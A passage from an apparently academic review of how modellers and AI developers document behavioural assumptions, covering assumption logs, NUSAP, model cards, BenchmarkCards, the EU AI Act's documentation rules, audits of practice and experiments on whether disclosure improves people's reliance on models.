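The agents in the Aarau simulation had far more practice than the residents. The question about repetition would have revealed this problem, which could easily go unnoticed in an ODD+D description. Wijermans and colleagues also warn that theories of decision-making from Western psychology may not fit other cultures, a problem that a standard form is unlikely to reveal.

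In July 2021, researchers used a mailing list and their own contacts to survey 117 modellers. About two-thirds usually gave their agents goals (69%) and memories (66%), but fewer included values (23%), culture (18%) or emotions (15%). Most (61%) let agents update the value of a variable, such as an estimate of a project's chance of winning. (The article's text gives this figure as 87% in one place, but its table counts 71 of the 117 modellers.) Only 18% let agents change their decision rules, and 10% let them work out new ones. These modellers may not be typical of the field, and the survey had no separate question about preferences that change.

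Nearly half of the respondents (48%) wanted to include each of the two more advanced kinds of learning in future. This suggests that many modellers keep their agents' rules fixed because changing rules are difficult to model, not because they think people never change. That would be a good reason, and modellers could document it with a statement such as "We kept voters' favourite causes fixed because we don't know how to model how they change."

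More realistic agents need more documentation. *Agent-based Computational Economics in Management Accounting Research* (2020) warns that models of people with limited knowledge and reasoning can become arbitrary. There is only one way to be perfectly rational, but a modeller who prefers forgetful, sociable voters, for example, has to decide how forgetful and how sociable they are. The article also points out that a simulation which reproduces a familiar pattern shows only that its explanation is possible. If sociable voters produce a realistic result, selfish ones might have done so too. Wijermans and colleagues hope that comparing rival decision models will become normal practice. This seems their most valuable suggestion, because it would show readers whether the choice of decision model affects the results.

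### Grading assumptions and looking for missing ones

An assumptions log is the simplest way to show policy analysts how far they can rely on an assumption about human behaviour. According to the current edition of *The AQuA Book*, which the Government Analysis Function published in July 2025, a log should describe each assumption, quantify its effect and reliability, and record who made it, when and why, and who signed it off. Requiring sign-off can prompt scrutiny. A named official would have had to approve Robodebt's assumption that people had steady earnings, and might have asked for evidence first.

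The *Assumptions and decision log guide* describes a civil-service template with 17 fields for each assumption. They include a description in plain English, the basis for the assumption, its place in the code, a numerical value with a range, and ratings for quality, sensitivity and risk. In one government project's *Assumptions and caveats log* (2021), for example, an assumption is rated green for quality if it is reliable and well understood, ideally because recent data support it, and green for impact if changing it would hardly affect the results.

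The guide gives analysts five sample assumptions to start from, such as that laboratories test samples consistently and that data collection has not changed. All five are about data, so an analyst could fill in every field for many assumptions of this kind without considering how the people in the data make decisions.

A red, amber or green rating also gives little information about why the evidence is weak. The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz developed a more detailed system called NUSAP, which stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Suppose the council surveys 400 residents and 30% say they would visit a new playground every month. The numeral is 30 and the unit is per cent of residents. The spread is about ±4.5 percentage points, from the usual formula for sampling error. The assessment is an overall judgement, such as "probably too high, because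 people overestimate how often they will go".

Pedigree describes how the analyst arrived at the number, usually with scores from 0 to 4. Analysts commonly score how closely the number matches what they want to know, how much data they have, how sound the method is, and whether anybody has checked the result independently. The playground figure might get 2 for the match, because intentions are only loosely related to visits, 3 for a decent sample, and 3 for a standard method. It would get 0 for checking if nobody had compared earlier survey answers with real visits, making the total 8 out of 16. A number with four scores of 2 would have the same total, so the council should publish the separate scores. The zero is the most useful score because it suggests counting visitors at an existing playground as the next step.

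NUSAP is useful for documenting behavioural assumptions because it records a number's spread (its statistical uncertainty) separately from its pedigree (the quality of the evidence and methods behind it). Behavioural assumptions often have a narrow spread but a poor pedigree. For example, surveying 40,000 residents about their future behaviour would reduce the margin of error to less than half a percentage point, but the residents might all misjudge that behaviour in the same way.

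Many important assumptions have no number, however. "Voters gain nothing from projects they didn't vote for" has no numeral, unit or spread. Penny Kloprogge, Jeroen van der Sluijs and Arthur Petersen adapted the idea of pedigree to such cases in a method they published in 2011. A group of reviewers goes through the calculation step by step, lists the assumptions, and picks out the important ones. For each of these, the reviewers consider:

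- whether the analyst chose it because of limited time, money or data
- how plausible it is
- how many reasonable alternatives there were
- whether other experts would have made the same choice
- whether the people with a stake in the result would accept it
- whether the analyst's own views or interests could have influenced it
- how much it affects the results

The analysts then test or replace the weakest assumptions and report what they found. The Aarau simulation's formula for the value of expensive projects would do badly in this review, because there were several reasonable alternatives and supporters of large projects would object. The quality of the review depends on who is in the group, however. Seven economists might agree that the assumption of self-interest is plausible, so the council should invite a few residents as well.

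Sensitivity auditing, which Andrea Saltelli and colleagues introduced in 2013, covers the whole of a study, including who framed the problem and what they wanted from the answer. It has seven rules, which the council could apply like this:

1. *Use mathematics wisely.* If a simple count would do, don't buy a neural network to make the recommendation look scientific.
2. *Look for assumptions.* Find out where the formula for residents' benefit came from and whether residents could have found it.
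3. *Check whether anyone has manipulated the uncertainty.* A vendor might report a turnout forecast of 18% when its tests gave anything from 10% to 26%. Somebody who opposes the vote might exaggerate the range to make planning look impossible.
4. *Find the weaknesses before your critics do.* Rerun the count with a different formula before publishing the winners.
5. *Be transparent.* Explain the software in terms that residents can understand.
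6. *Solve the right problem.* A more accurate count won't help if residents are angry about how officials chose the shortlist.
7. *Test thoroughly.* Change several assumptions together as well as one at a time. A traveller may be able to catch her flight despite a late bus, or despite a long security queue, and still miss it if both happen.

The European Commission's guidelines suggest sensitivity auditing when the people affected disagree about what the problem is. Saltelli, in *Five lessons to improve how models serve society*, shares Boden and McKendrick's worry that modellers play down uncertainty to protect their credibility, so it helps if someone else does the audit. But the rules of sensitivity auditing don't prompt auditors to look for assumptions about people. An auditor looking for assumptions under the second rule may well find the discount rate and the missing data before considering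 whether voters in the model can change their minds. ODD+D would be a good supplement because it lists where to look for assumptions about behaviour.

### Documents for machine-learning systems

The best-known documentation formats in machine learning describe models and datasets. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short summaries of what a model is for, how well it works for different groups, what data its developers used, and what could go wrong. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018. A datasheet answers questions about why a dataset was created, what it contains, who collected it and how, and which uses would be unwise. Gebru and colleagues revised the questions in 2021, after teams at technology companies had tried them. Later formats are narrower. EvalCards, for example, proposed in 2025, standardise how developers report a model's test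 results.

A model card can show a council that software predicts young residents' votes badly, and a datasheet can show that the data included few young residents. But neither document has a standard place for assumptions about how people decide. Suppose the software learned from ballots on which residents had to support at least three projects. A good datasheet would include this rule, but it might not state that the software treats every choice as sincere.

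A document that developers write once is also a poor fit for software that keeps learning. In 2022 Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports for systems that adjust to the responses they get. For example, a participatory budgeting website might learn which projects to show first by counting clicks. Its Reward Report would state what the designers want to achieve, why they chose clicks as the reward, what else they measure in case clicks are misleading, and how residents can complain. The designers also decide in advance when they will review the system, and add to the report whenever they change the system.

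This is the only one of the three documents that deals directly with how a system affects its users. If residents start to ignore small projects after the website has moved those projects to page four, the next update should mention the change. The designers would still have to work out whether the website had reflected residents' preferences or changed them, and they couldn't do that from click counts alone.

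Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, describe a document for benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. They were responding to a problem in medicine, where language models do well in tests but disappoint in use. In one study, models identified the right condition 95% of the time when doctors had written out all the relevant facts. Members of the public who consulted the same models identified it 34% of the time, no better than people without AI.

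Their BenchmarkCard has two halves. A test's designers fill in the first half once, with facts such as who wrote the questions and whether the model or a person makes the final decision. Anyone who wants to use the model then fills in the second half, a column headed "Holds at deployment?" For the medical study, the designers would write that experienced doctors wrote the questions and that the model's answer counted as the final decision. A clinic planning to offer the model to patients would write "No" beside both, because patients describe their own symptoms and may ignore the advice.

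Raman and colleagues separate *task* assumptions, which researchers can test by comparing conversations, from *outcome* assumptions, which they can test only by finding out what people do. They estimate how much each contributed to the fall from 95% to 34%:

- Patients' own descriptions instead of doctors': 95% to 83%, a loss of 12 points
- A back-and-forth conversation instead of a single question: 83% to 64%, a loss of 19 points
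- Everything else: 64% to 34%, a loss of 30 points

They attribute the last 30 points to outcome assumptions, such as that people follow the advice. This is a bit hasty, because those points are what was left over and would include any other difference between the tests and the trial. They acknowledge that the first two figures would also change if they had taken the steps in a different order. Still, the estimate is good evidence that a better test would not have been enough.

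The approach is easy to apply to voting tools. Suppose a developer tests a voting chatbot with carefully worded questions about party policy. The task assumption is that voters will ask similar questions, which the developer could check with a few hundred real conversations. The outcome assumption is that voters who get correct answers will choose a party that suits them, which would take an experiment with voters to check. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether BenchmarkCards improve anything.

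### A completed assumptions record

The most useful parts of these methods fit into one table, shown here for five assumptions in the Aarau simulation. Adams and colleagues give the reason for assuming self-interest, but the reasons for the last two assumptions are ones that a modeller might plausibly give.

| Assumption | Reason | Evidence | Who could dispute it | What changes if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
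| Voters care only about their own reward | If even selfish voters gain by compromising, nobody can object that it isn't in their interest | Not tested, though a survey before the vote asked residents whether they would rather benefit themselves or everyone | Residents who vote for things they will never use | Probably little, since generous voters should compromise at least as readily |
| Voters gain nothing from a winning project they didn't vote for | None given | None, and people can use a playground however they voted | Parents, and anyone else who uses public facilities | Agents have less reason to back likely winners, so the advice to compromise may be wrong |
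| A project's value rises with the logarithm of its cost in francs | None given | None, and an earlier study by two of the same researchers used another formula | Supporters of large projects | If value rises in proportion to cost, agents may stop preferring cheap projects |
| Voters favour every cause served by every project they voted for | Ballots don't show which cause attracted a voter | Not tested, though some voters named their causes in the survey | Residents who chose a project for one cause, or only to reach the three-project minimum | Some agents pursue causes that the real voters don't care about |
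| Voters' favourite causes stay the same | People's causes probably last longer than their opinions of single projects | Not tested, though researchers asked residents after the vote whether their preferences had changed | Campaigners, and residents who learned something new before the vote | Advice worked out before a campaign may be out of date by voting day |

The column on who could dispute an assumption isn't standard in an assumptions log, but it is worth adding because it shows the council whom to ask. A parent could quickly explain what is wrong with the assumption about playgrounds, while an expert in neural networks might never think of it.

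The record also shows which assumptions are worth paying to test. The logarithm is cheap to test and matters more than self-interest, the assumption that critics of economics would probably attack first. Testing the assumption about fixed causes would take more work, since somebody would have to ask the same residents about their causes before and after a campaign.

### What the methods leave out

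This table shows whether each method prompts the modeller to state what people want, whether those wants can change, why the modeller made the assumption, and how the assumption affects the results.

| Method | What people want | Whether it can change | Reasons | Effect on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | Yes | Learning only | Recommended | No |
| ODD+D | Yes | Learning only | Yes | No |
| Wijermans and colleagues' questions | Partly | Learning only | Yes | Suggested |
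| Assumptions log | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| NUSAP | No | No | For numbers | Only with a separate analysis |
| Kloprogge and colleagues' review | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitivity auditing | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Model cards and datasheets | No | No | Partly | No |
| Reward Reports | Partly | Partly | Yes | By monitoring the system in use |
| BenchmarkCards | No | No | No | By later tests |

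A "no" means only that the method has no prompt for the subject. A thoughtful analyst could still note in an assumptions log that the model treats preferences as fixed. But people use forms because they can't rely on remembering everything, and a modeller who has never thought of preferences as changeable is unlikely to record this unprompted.

The simulation methods describe people well but are poor at testing whether the description matters, while the policy methods have the opposite strength and weakness. A council could fix this without a new protocol by using ODD+D's questions to find the assumptions, recording them in a log, and adding one question of its own: "Could what people want change before the decision, and could this tool change it?"

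### Long forms and box-ticking

The danger of all these forms is that people will fill them in without thinking. *What makes a good model?* (Garnham, Hill O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 36 papers on policy simulation and found broad support for documenting assumptions, with separate versions for analysts, policymakers and the public. It also found that good documentation takes a lot of time and skill, and that simplifying it for non-experts can make it misleading. Most of the papers were by experienced modellers, and very few had gathered the views of the policymakers who are supposed to read the documents.

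If a model has 200 assumptions, completing all 17 fields for each means writing 3,400 entries. At two minutes per entry, this would take 113 hours, and most entries would be worthless because nobody can weigh the evidence for an assumption in two minutes. Someone who only wants to fill in the boxes can also complete any form without telling the reader anything, for example by writing "agents maximise utility" under the question about objectives.

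The usual reply is that only influential assumptions need full documentation. The Government Analysis Function recommends matching effort to risk, with more effort for analysis that is new, complex or likely to affect the public. If the same team wrote one line for each of the 200 assumptions and spent ten minutes on every field for the ten most influential, the work would take about 35 hours, and the team would give those ten some real thought. Raman and colleagues add that checking assumptions can save money, because a team that finds one to be sound can use a simpler evaluation. This argument is more convincing for their task assumptions, which can be checked with a few sample conversations, than for outcome assumptions, which may need an experiment.

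Proportionality also has a weakness, because somebody has to decide which assumptions are influential before anyone has tested them. A modeller will naturally pick the ones that already seem doubtful. The modeller would probably have given the logarithm of cost one line, as a routine choice of formula, and nobody would have looked at it again.

It helps to have someone other than the analyst make the selection. *The AQuA Book* already requires the person who checks an analysis to be independent of the person who did it. The checker could read the one-line list with two or three residents and choose the ten assumptions with them. If an assumption is easy to vary, the team should change it and rerun the model, which is a more reliable way to judge whether it matters than asking anyone's opinion.

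Filling in a form can also be worthwhile even if hardly anyone reads it. Grimm and colleagues say that ODD had the unexpected benefit of leading modellers to formulate their models more rigorously, because the headings reminded them of decisions they had not yet made. Grimm and colleagues invented the format, and they are reporting an impression rather than an experimental result. The benefit is plausible, provided that modellers start the form while they can still change the model. For example, a programmer who has to write down why benefit should rise with cost may realise there is no good reason, and ask the council what it wants.

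## What the rules require and what modellers write down

Few modellers enjoy writing down their assumptions, so it matters whether a law, an employer or a profession requires them to. The most prominent such law, the European Union's AI Act of 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as marking exams or choosing between job applicants. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must write a technical file before selling the system.

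### The technical file and its readers

*Annex IV* of the Act requires providers to describe, in the system's technical documentation, "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", including assumptions about the people the system will assess or advise. They must also explain what the system optimises for. If the Aarau simulation were a high-risk system, its builders would have to explain why they valued projects by the logarithm of cost, which their article does not do.

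However, providers decide which choices are "key", and the annex does not require them to state what would change if an assumption were false. A provider could comply by filling in the first two columns of the assumptions record for Aarau, the assumption and the reason, and leaving out the assumption's effect on the results.

Hardly anyone gets to read the file. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Article 11, under which the file is meant to let national authorities and notified bodies (organisations licensed to check products) assess whether the system complies. Providers of election tools assess their own compliance, so quite possibly no outsider will read the file unless an authority asks for it. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to design. Adding a line for assumptions to that form could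 make more difference than the wording of the annex.

The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, gets instructions instead. Article 13 requires these to cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known limits and risks, and whatever the deployer needs to interpret its output, but it doesn't mention assumptions. A city that licensed software to predict residents' votes might read that the predictions are less accurate for people under 25, without learning that the software assumes young people who don't vote want the same things as those who do. A conscientious provider would include this assumption among the limits, but one that left it out could plausibly argue that Article 13 didn't require it.

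Providers must register most high-risk systems in a public EU database, where residents can read a brief description of how each one works and, except in policing and migration, the instructions for use. The database does not include the reasons and assumptions in the technical file.

### Which voting tools count as high-risk

Point 8(b) of Annex III covers AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. It exempts systems whose output people don't encounter directly, such as tools for organising a campaign. The European Commission's *Recital 62* explains that legislators were worried about outside interference with the right to vote.

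The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set two conditions for the rule to apply. The provider must intend the system to influence an election or its voters, and people must be directly exposed to the output. The rule covers local as well as national votes, regardless of who uses the system or whether it changes how anyone votes. The table shows how the draft treats some common tools.

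| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI system that matches voters with parties | Yes | Its recommendations can steer voters towards a party |
| Campaign chatbot that argues for a candidate | Yes | It tries to persuade voters directly |
| Software that schedules rallies or manages volunteers | No | Voters never see its output |
| Program that drafts slogans for a party to review | No | It only helps the party prepare its material |
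| Machine that scans and counts ballots | No | Its purpose is not to influence anyone |
| University model of how people vote | No | Its purpose is research |

A footnote in the draft excludes many voting advice websites, because a fixed questionnaire with fixed scoring isn't an AI system. On that reading, the Act probably doesn't apply to Wahl-O-Mat, which adds up the differences between a voter's answers and each party's, but it would apply to a chatbot that asked the same 38 questions, drew its own conclusions and named a party. The scoring formula is still an important assumption, since a different one can give a voter a different best match.

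A law about AI can reasonably exclude fixed formulas, because a published formula is much easier to check than a neural network. But this also excludes some of the most harmful assumptions. Although exams and welfare benefits are both high-risk areas under the Act, a similar law in Australia or England would probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging or Ofqual's grading formula, because officials had written both rules in advance.

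Chatbots that only provide information are harder to classify. The draft excludes a general chatbot that refuses to give voting advice or offers only neutral facts about parties. WAHLWEISE would probably be high-risk, because the website promised to help voters choose a party and the Commission considers advertising when judging a system's purpose. *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy, supports the draft but calls for a clearer rule for general-purpose chatbots that answer election questions without such safeguards.

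Suppose a council uses a simulation like the one of Aarau to choose between equal shares and the greedy rule, and only officials see the results. Choosing a counting rule arguably influences the outcome of a vote, since the Commission gives redrawing constituency boundaries as an example of such influence. But the exemption probably applies because residents never see the results, so nobody would have to write the file. Redistricting software would probably also be exempt if only the mapmakers saw its output, which makes the Commission's example rather puzzling.

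A simulation may not count as an AI system under the Act. Belfrage, Lorig and colleagues (2025), in *The Transparency Imperative*, compared agent-based models with the Act's definition, which covers systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce predictions or recommendations. The models do produce predictions, but their agents act on their own only inside the simulation, and an analyst normally interprets the results. Belfrage and colleagues think courts will have to decide whether the Act applies, and advise modellers to assume until then that it does. A council that doesn't want to wait could copy Annex IV's sentence about assumptions into its contract with the vendor.

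The same simulation might come under the Act if the council used it to tell residents which projects to support, because residents would then see its advice. That would still depend on whether participatory budgeting counts as a local referendum, which the draft doesn't address. It is odd that the duty to document an assumption depends on who sees the output, when the assumption can affect residents either way.

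EPD raises a similar objection about campaigns. A program that analyses voters' data may look like research, but a party can use its results to decide who sees which advertisement. EPD wants the Act to cover such programs whenever their output is used to shape messages to voters. This would be a better test, because a bad assumption can affect voters who never see the software.

### A later deadline

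Providers of these systems don't yet have to comply. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but nine days before it, the EU published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that moved the date for systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The amendment cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national supervision as the reasons. Only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date.

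Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU has only postponed the rules and has not reduced what she sees as excessive demands on providers. For voters, the delay means that France will hold its April 2027 presidential election before anyone has to document the assumptions in a voting chatbot. A chatbot already on the market when the rules take effect will also be exempt until its provider significantly changes its design.

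### British, medical and professional standards

The British government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is almost the opposite of the technical file. Central government departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. Each record has a short summary for general readers and a longer section on the tool's purpose, model, data and risks, the alternatives officials considered, and people's role in the decision.

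Anyone can read these records, but the template has no field for assumptions. An official who thought to mention them could do so in the model description or under risks. The standard is voluntary for local councils, so the council in the running example wouldn't need to publish a record for its budgeting software. A better rule would apply Annex IV's requirement to document assumptions to a public record like the British one.

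Health economists have explicitly asked modellers to describe their assumptions since 2012, when a joint task force of two professional societies, ISPOR and the Society for Medical Decision Making (SMDM), defined transparency as "clearly describing the model structure, equations, parameter values, and assumptions" so that interested parties can understand the model. Sampson and colleagues object that this definition can mean almost anything because it doesn't specify how clear the description must be, who counts as an interested party, or what it takes to understand a model, which leaves modellers unable to prove that they have complied.

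The task force gives more definite practical advice, recommending that every model have a plain description that anybody can read and a technical one for experts, shared under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. This is close to what residents and an independent reviewer would need from the council's software. But guidelines alone don't seem to have been enough. Seven years later, Sampson and colleagues wrote that modellers still routinely reported their work in ways that didn't help others to examine or replicate it.

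Diabetes modellers also check one another's work without relying on written descriptions. Members of the Mount Hood network meet every two years, run the same scenarios through their models and compare the results. In the network's fifth challenge, eight groups attempted four tasks, such as reproducing the results of major clinical trials. When two models give different results for the same patients, their builders have a reason to look for the assumption responsible, which may be one that neither had thought to write down. Modellers of participatory budgeting could compare their models in the same way using Aarau's ballots.

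The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society for computing professionals, tells members in its 2018 code of ethics to be transparent and to disclose a system's relevant capabilities, limitations and potential problems to "the appropriate parties". The code doesn't mention modelling assumptions, but an assumption that could reverse a recommendation is surely a relevant limitation, so a programmer who follows the code should disclose it. Programmers have to judge for themselves whether residents are appropriate parties, and the ACM has no power over programmers who aren't members.

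### What policy modellers document

Belfrage and colleagues also checked how well modellers document simulations for policymakers. They took 34 publications from an earlier review and looked for evidence of three things:

- *Specification*: the modellers had included a standard description such as ODD, or put the model's code in an online repository.
- *Validation*: they had tested the model, for example with sensitivity analysis or by asking experts whether the results looked plausible.
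- *Reporting*: they had given written results to the organisation that would use them.

Three of the 34 publications (8.8%) reported all three. Validation was by far the most commonly reported, at 94%. Belfrage and colleagues then applied a stricter test, in which a specification needed both a standard description and the code, and an expert's opinion no longer counted as validation. No publication passed all three parts, and eight passed none.

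These figures measure only what modellers reported, and some modellers may have done more. A team could easily have sent a ministry a written summary without mentioning it in a journal article. The figures are also a weak measure of whether modellers explained their assumptions. A modeller would pass the first test for specification by uploading code without explanation, but would fail it after explaining every behavioural assumption in the article if they used no standard format and published no code.

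Belfrage and colleagues recount that epidemiologists at Imperial College London influenced governments around the world with their pandemic model in 2020, and that critics then attacked them for not disclosing how it worked. Yet their March 2020 report did state some crucial behavioural assumptions, such as that 70% of households would comply when someone with symptoms was told to isolate at home. A minister who doubted that figure could have asked for results with 50%. The critics still had good reason to want the code, because nobody could check the other assumptions or the programming without it.

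### What developers put in model cards

Researchers have audited model cards on a much larger scale, mostly on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the models on the site had a card. *ES-Trace* (2026) reports that developers were least likely to complete the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. A reader would most naturally look for a doubtful assumption in the limitations section.

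That sample included many models that hardly anybody used. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 and found that 498 had a card. Popular datasets are also more likely to be documented. *Studying AI Act Mentions* cites an audit that found documentation for 86% of the 100 most-downloaded datasets, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. The problem with popular models is therefore what developers leave out of the card.

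The study of the 500 models found that the quality of the cards varied widely. It looked for safety-related keywords, licences and rules on acceptable use. Keywords are a crude measure, because a card may mention safety only to state that the model has not been tested for it.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, an even larger audit from July 2026, scored 97,940 automatically generated inventories, each listing what a model consists of and where it came from. Information from model cards was the least complete of five categories, averaging 19.5%. Some of that shortfall may come from the software, which can miss a limitation that a developer describes in an ordinary paragraph.

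Smaller audits give a better idea of what developers choose to write about. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 cards in 11 categories. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but only about 20% covered how to interpret the model's workings. The categories also included limitations, bias and intended use, but none was for assumptions, so a developer could have got full marks without stating any.

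In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared practice with what ethicists ask for. They extracted 43 ethical requirements from 26 sets of guidelines, three documentation formats, three earlier studies of model cards and ten actual cards. All ten cards described the quality of the model's data, training or test results. None explained how the developers would make sure the model stayed accurate, although many of the guidelines ask for this.

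That omission matters for behavioural assumptions because developers who have no plan to check a model again are in effect assuming that people will keep behaving as they did in the training data. Ten cards are too few to show how common the omission is, but the selection should have made developers look better than average, because five came from a group that earlier studies had praised. Most of the ten were for general-purpose models, such as one that transcribes speech, so they may not resemble the documents that come with a voting tool.

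*Studying AI Act Mentions* points out that most audits of this kind took place before the AI Act applied. Even after Annex IV takes effect, audits of public cards won't show whether providers comply, because the assumptions will be in files that outsiders can't read. Supervisory authorities would have to audit those files, or at least publish figures on how many contain the required reasons.

### Why some modellers want to be open

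Rules may matter less if modellers have their own reasons to be open. In *Ensuring Transparency in Computational Modeling*, Fleischmann and Wallace grouped the reasons that emerged from their 14 interviews as political, economic and legal. The political reasons concerned the position of a model's users. One modeller had refused to turn a manual process into a black box, explaining, "I don't like taking things away from people who know what they're doing". Others wanted users to understand the trade-offs behind decisions they would be responsible for.

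The main economic argument for openness was that it protects a company from its own staff. One modeller described dealmakers who preferred a black box because only they would know its constraints and they could earn more commission. The company wanted the right price, and an open model made that easier to find. The legal argument came from a project whose users had to be able to justify their decisions in court, so the modellers could not use a black box.

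Modellers also found ways to be open without giving up more complicated methods. One built an understandable model to produce the recommendation, then used a black-box model to check it. A council could likewise rank the projects with a simple formula and investigate whenever a neural network ranked them differently.

The interviewers asked about values in general, so the modellers who talked about openness brought it up themselves, which makes it less likely that they were trying to please the interviewers. But the participants were volunteers from one laboratory, not all of them mentioned openness, and Fleischmann and Wallace say that the group doesn't represent modellers as a whole. The article also doesn't compare what the modellers said they valued with the documents they wrote.

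Most of the reasons modellers gave for openness concern the user or the company. A few mentioned explaining decisions to customers, partly to keep their business. A council's residents can't take their business elsewhere, and the vendor's client is the council. A vendor therefore has much less economic reason to explain an assumption to residents, who need a rule more than customers do.

### Reading documents for their assumptions

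None of these large audits measured how often modellers state their assumptions about people. The nearest evidence comes from smaller reviews, such as Grimm and colleagues' review of ODD descriptions and Stockinger and colleagues' review of voting advice websites.

The two kinds of audit would give different results for the Aarau simulation. Its code is public, so it would pass Belfrage and colleagues' first test for specification. But an auditor who looked for the modellers' reasons for the five behavioural assumptions in the record would find a reason for only one, self-interest.

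An audit of this kind is slow because the documents won't show what the modeller left out. The auditor has to study the model first, list its assumptions about people using questions like those in ODD+D, and then check which ones the modeller disclosed. Two auditors should make the lists separately, since they may disagree about what counts as an assumption. If each model took the pair a day, they could examine 30 simulations, nearly as many as Belfrage and colleagues had in their sample, in about six working weeks.

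## Experiments on whether disclosure helps people use a model

An experiment is needed to show whether disclosing a model's assumptions helps readers make better decisions, because an audit can only check whether modellers wrote the assumptions down. Suppose councillors read that their software assumes residents' preferences haven't changed since an October survey. This might help them *understand* the software well enough to predict what it would recommend after a campaign. It might help them *rely* on it sensibly, by following good recommendations and rejecting bad ones. Or it might help them and the residents *contest* a recommendation, by raising a specific objection with someone who can act on it.

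Researchers often measure reliance badly because they overlook that a warning can make people reject good recommendations as well as bad ones. Suppose councillors see 100 of each. Without a warning, they accept 80 good recommendations and 60 bad ones. With a warning, they accept 60 good ones and 40 bad ones. They accept fewer bad recommendations, but they also reject more good ones, so they make 120 correct decisions either way.

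No published experiment seems to have compared the decisions of people who were told about a behavioural assumption, such as fixed preferences, with those of people who were not. The available evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of disclosure.

### Assistants that state their assumptions

In the closest test so far, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent that answers questions by browsing the web. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged the correctness of eight of the agent's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants saw the usual record of the agent's steps for every answer, and for four answers they also saw a list of the question's requirements and the agent's assumptions. One participant liked seeing that the agent had considered several breeds of dog and chosen the most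 common.

Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or by two correct judgements out of the 48 in each condition. This is a very small standardised effect (0.18). The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in each condition, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers. When participants caught an error, their average time fell from 271 to 230 seconds (an effect of −0.65, though the study was too small to rule out chance). When they missed one, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale (an effect of 0.85).

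A list of assumptions can apparently reassure people. One participant wrote that the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, and so accepted the result. A councillor might react similarly to "assumes preferences are fixed" if they hadn't considered that campaigns can change preferences. But the sample of twelve people was very small. The new interface also added highlighting, links and a summary, so the effect of the assumptions alone is unknown. Some participants wanted to change an assumption and have the agent try again. The interface didn't allow this, so the experiment measured whether people relied on the agent's results but not how they would contest them.

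An assistant can also ask people what they want instead of assuming it. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make three everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock. The assistant asked half the participants two questions about their preferences before answering. In two of the three decisions, its answer broke a requirement participants had been given, for example that someone must install the lock within a week.

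People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood, spent less time reviewing its answers, and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the change. They were also more likely to accept a mistake on a subject the assistant had asked about. It was partly reasonable for them to accept more answers, because the answers took their preferences into account, but this doesn't justify accepting answers that broke requirements. A voting chatbot that asks about tax before recommending a party might similarly make voters less careful about checking its claims on tax.

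*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) describes a tool that automatically lists the assumptions a language model made when it wrote a program from an incomplete request. For example, when asked to find two numbers that add up to a target, one model assumed that the user wanted the numbers' positions in the list. Across 180 tasks, the programs contained an average of 3.8 such assumptions. The best open-source set-up scored 0.66 out of 1 on a strict test that combines the share of assumptions found with the share of listed ones that were correct. The models in that test are now well out of date.

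The tool also lets a programmer change an assumption and have only the affected code rewritten. This is a simple way to contest an assumption, although 17% of the rewritten programs no longer compiled. Wu leaves it to future studies to test whether the tool improves programmers' decisions. The tool's categories of assumptions include data formats and security, but none is about how people behave.

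### Warnings, explanations and stated uncertainty

General warnings seem to make people more cautious about a model's advice but no better at judging when to follow it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities in images with advice from a language model. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting words where the model's uncertainty was high, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. All three reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some cases, but they generally didn't improve people's ability to tell when to follow it. In some conditions, people became more confident after making bad decisions.

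*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a study of people answering factual questions with ChatGPT, followed by a large controlled experiment on features of its answers. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the answers cited sources or when their explanations contained inconsistencies. A plausible reason is that a fluent explanation only gives readers more to agree with, and a source or a contradiction gives them something to check.

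Officials often worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave 1,122 people a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some read only a single figure, some read the figure with a range, and some read the figure with a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with people who saw only the figure.

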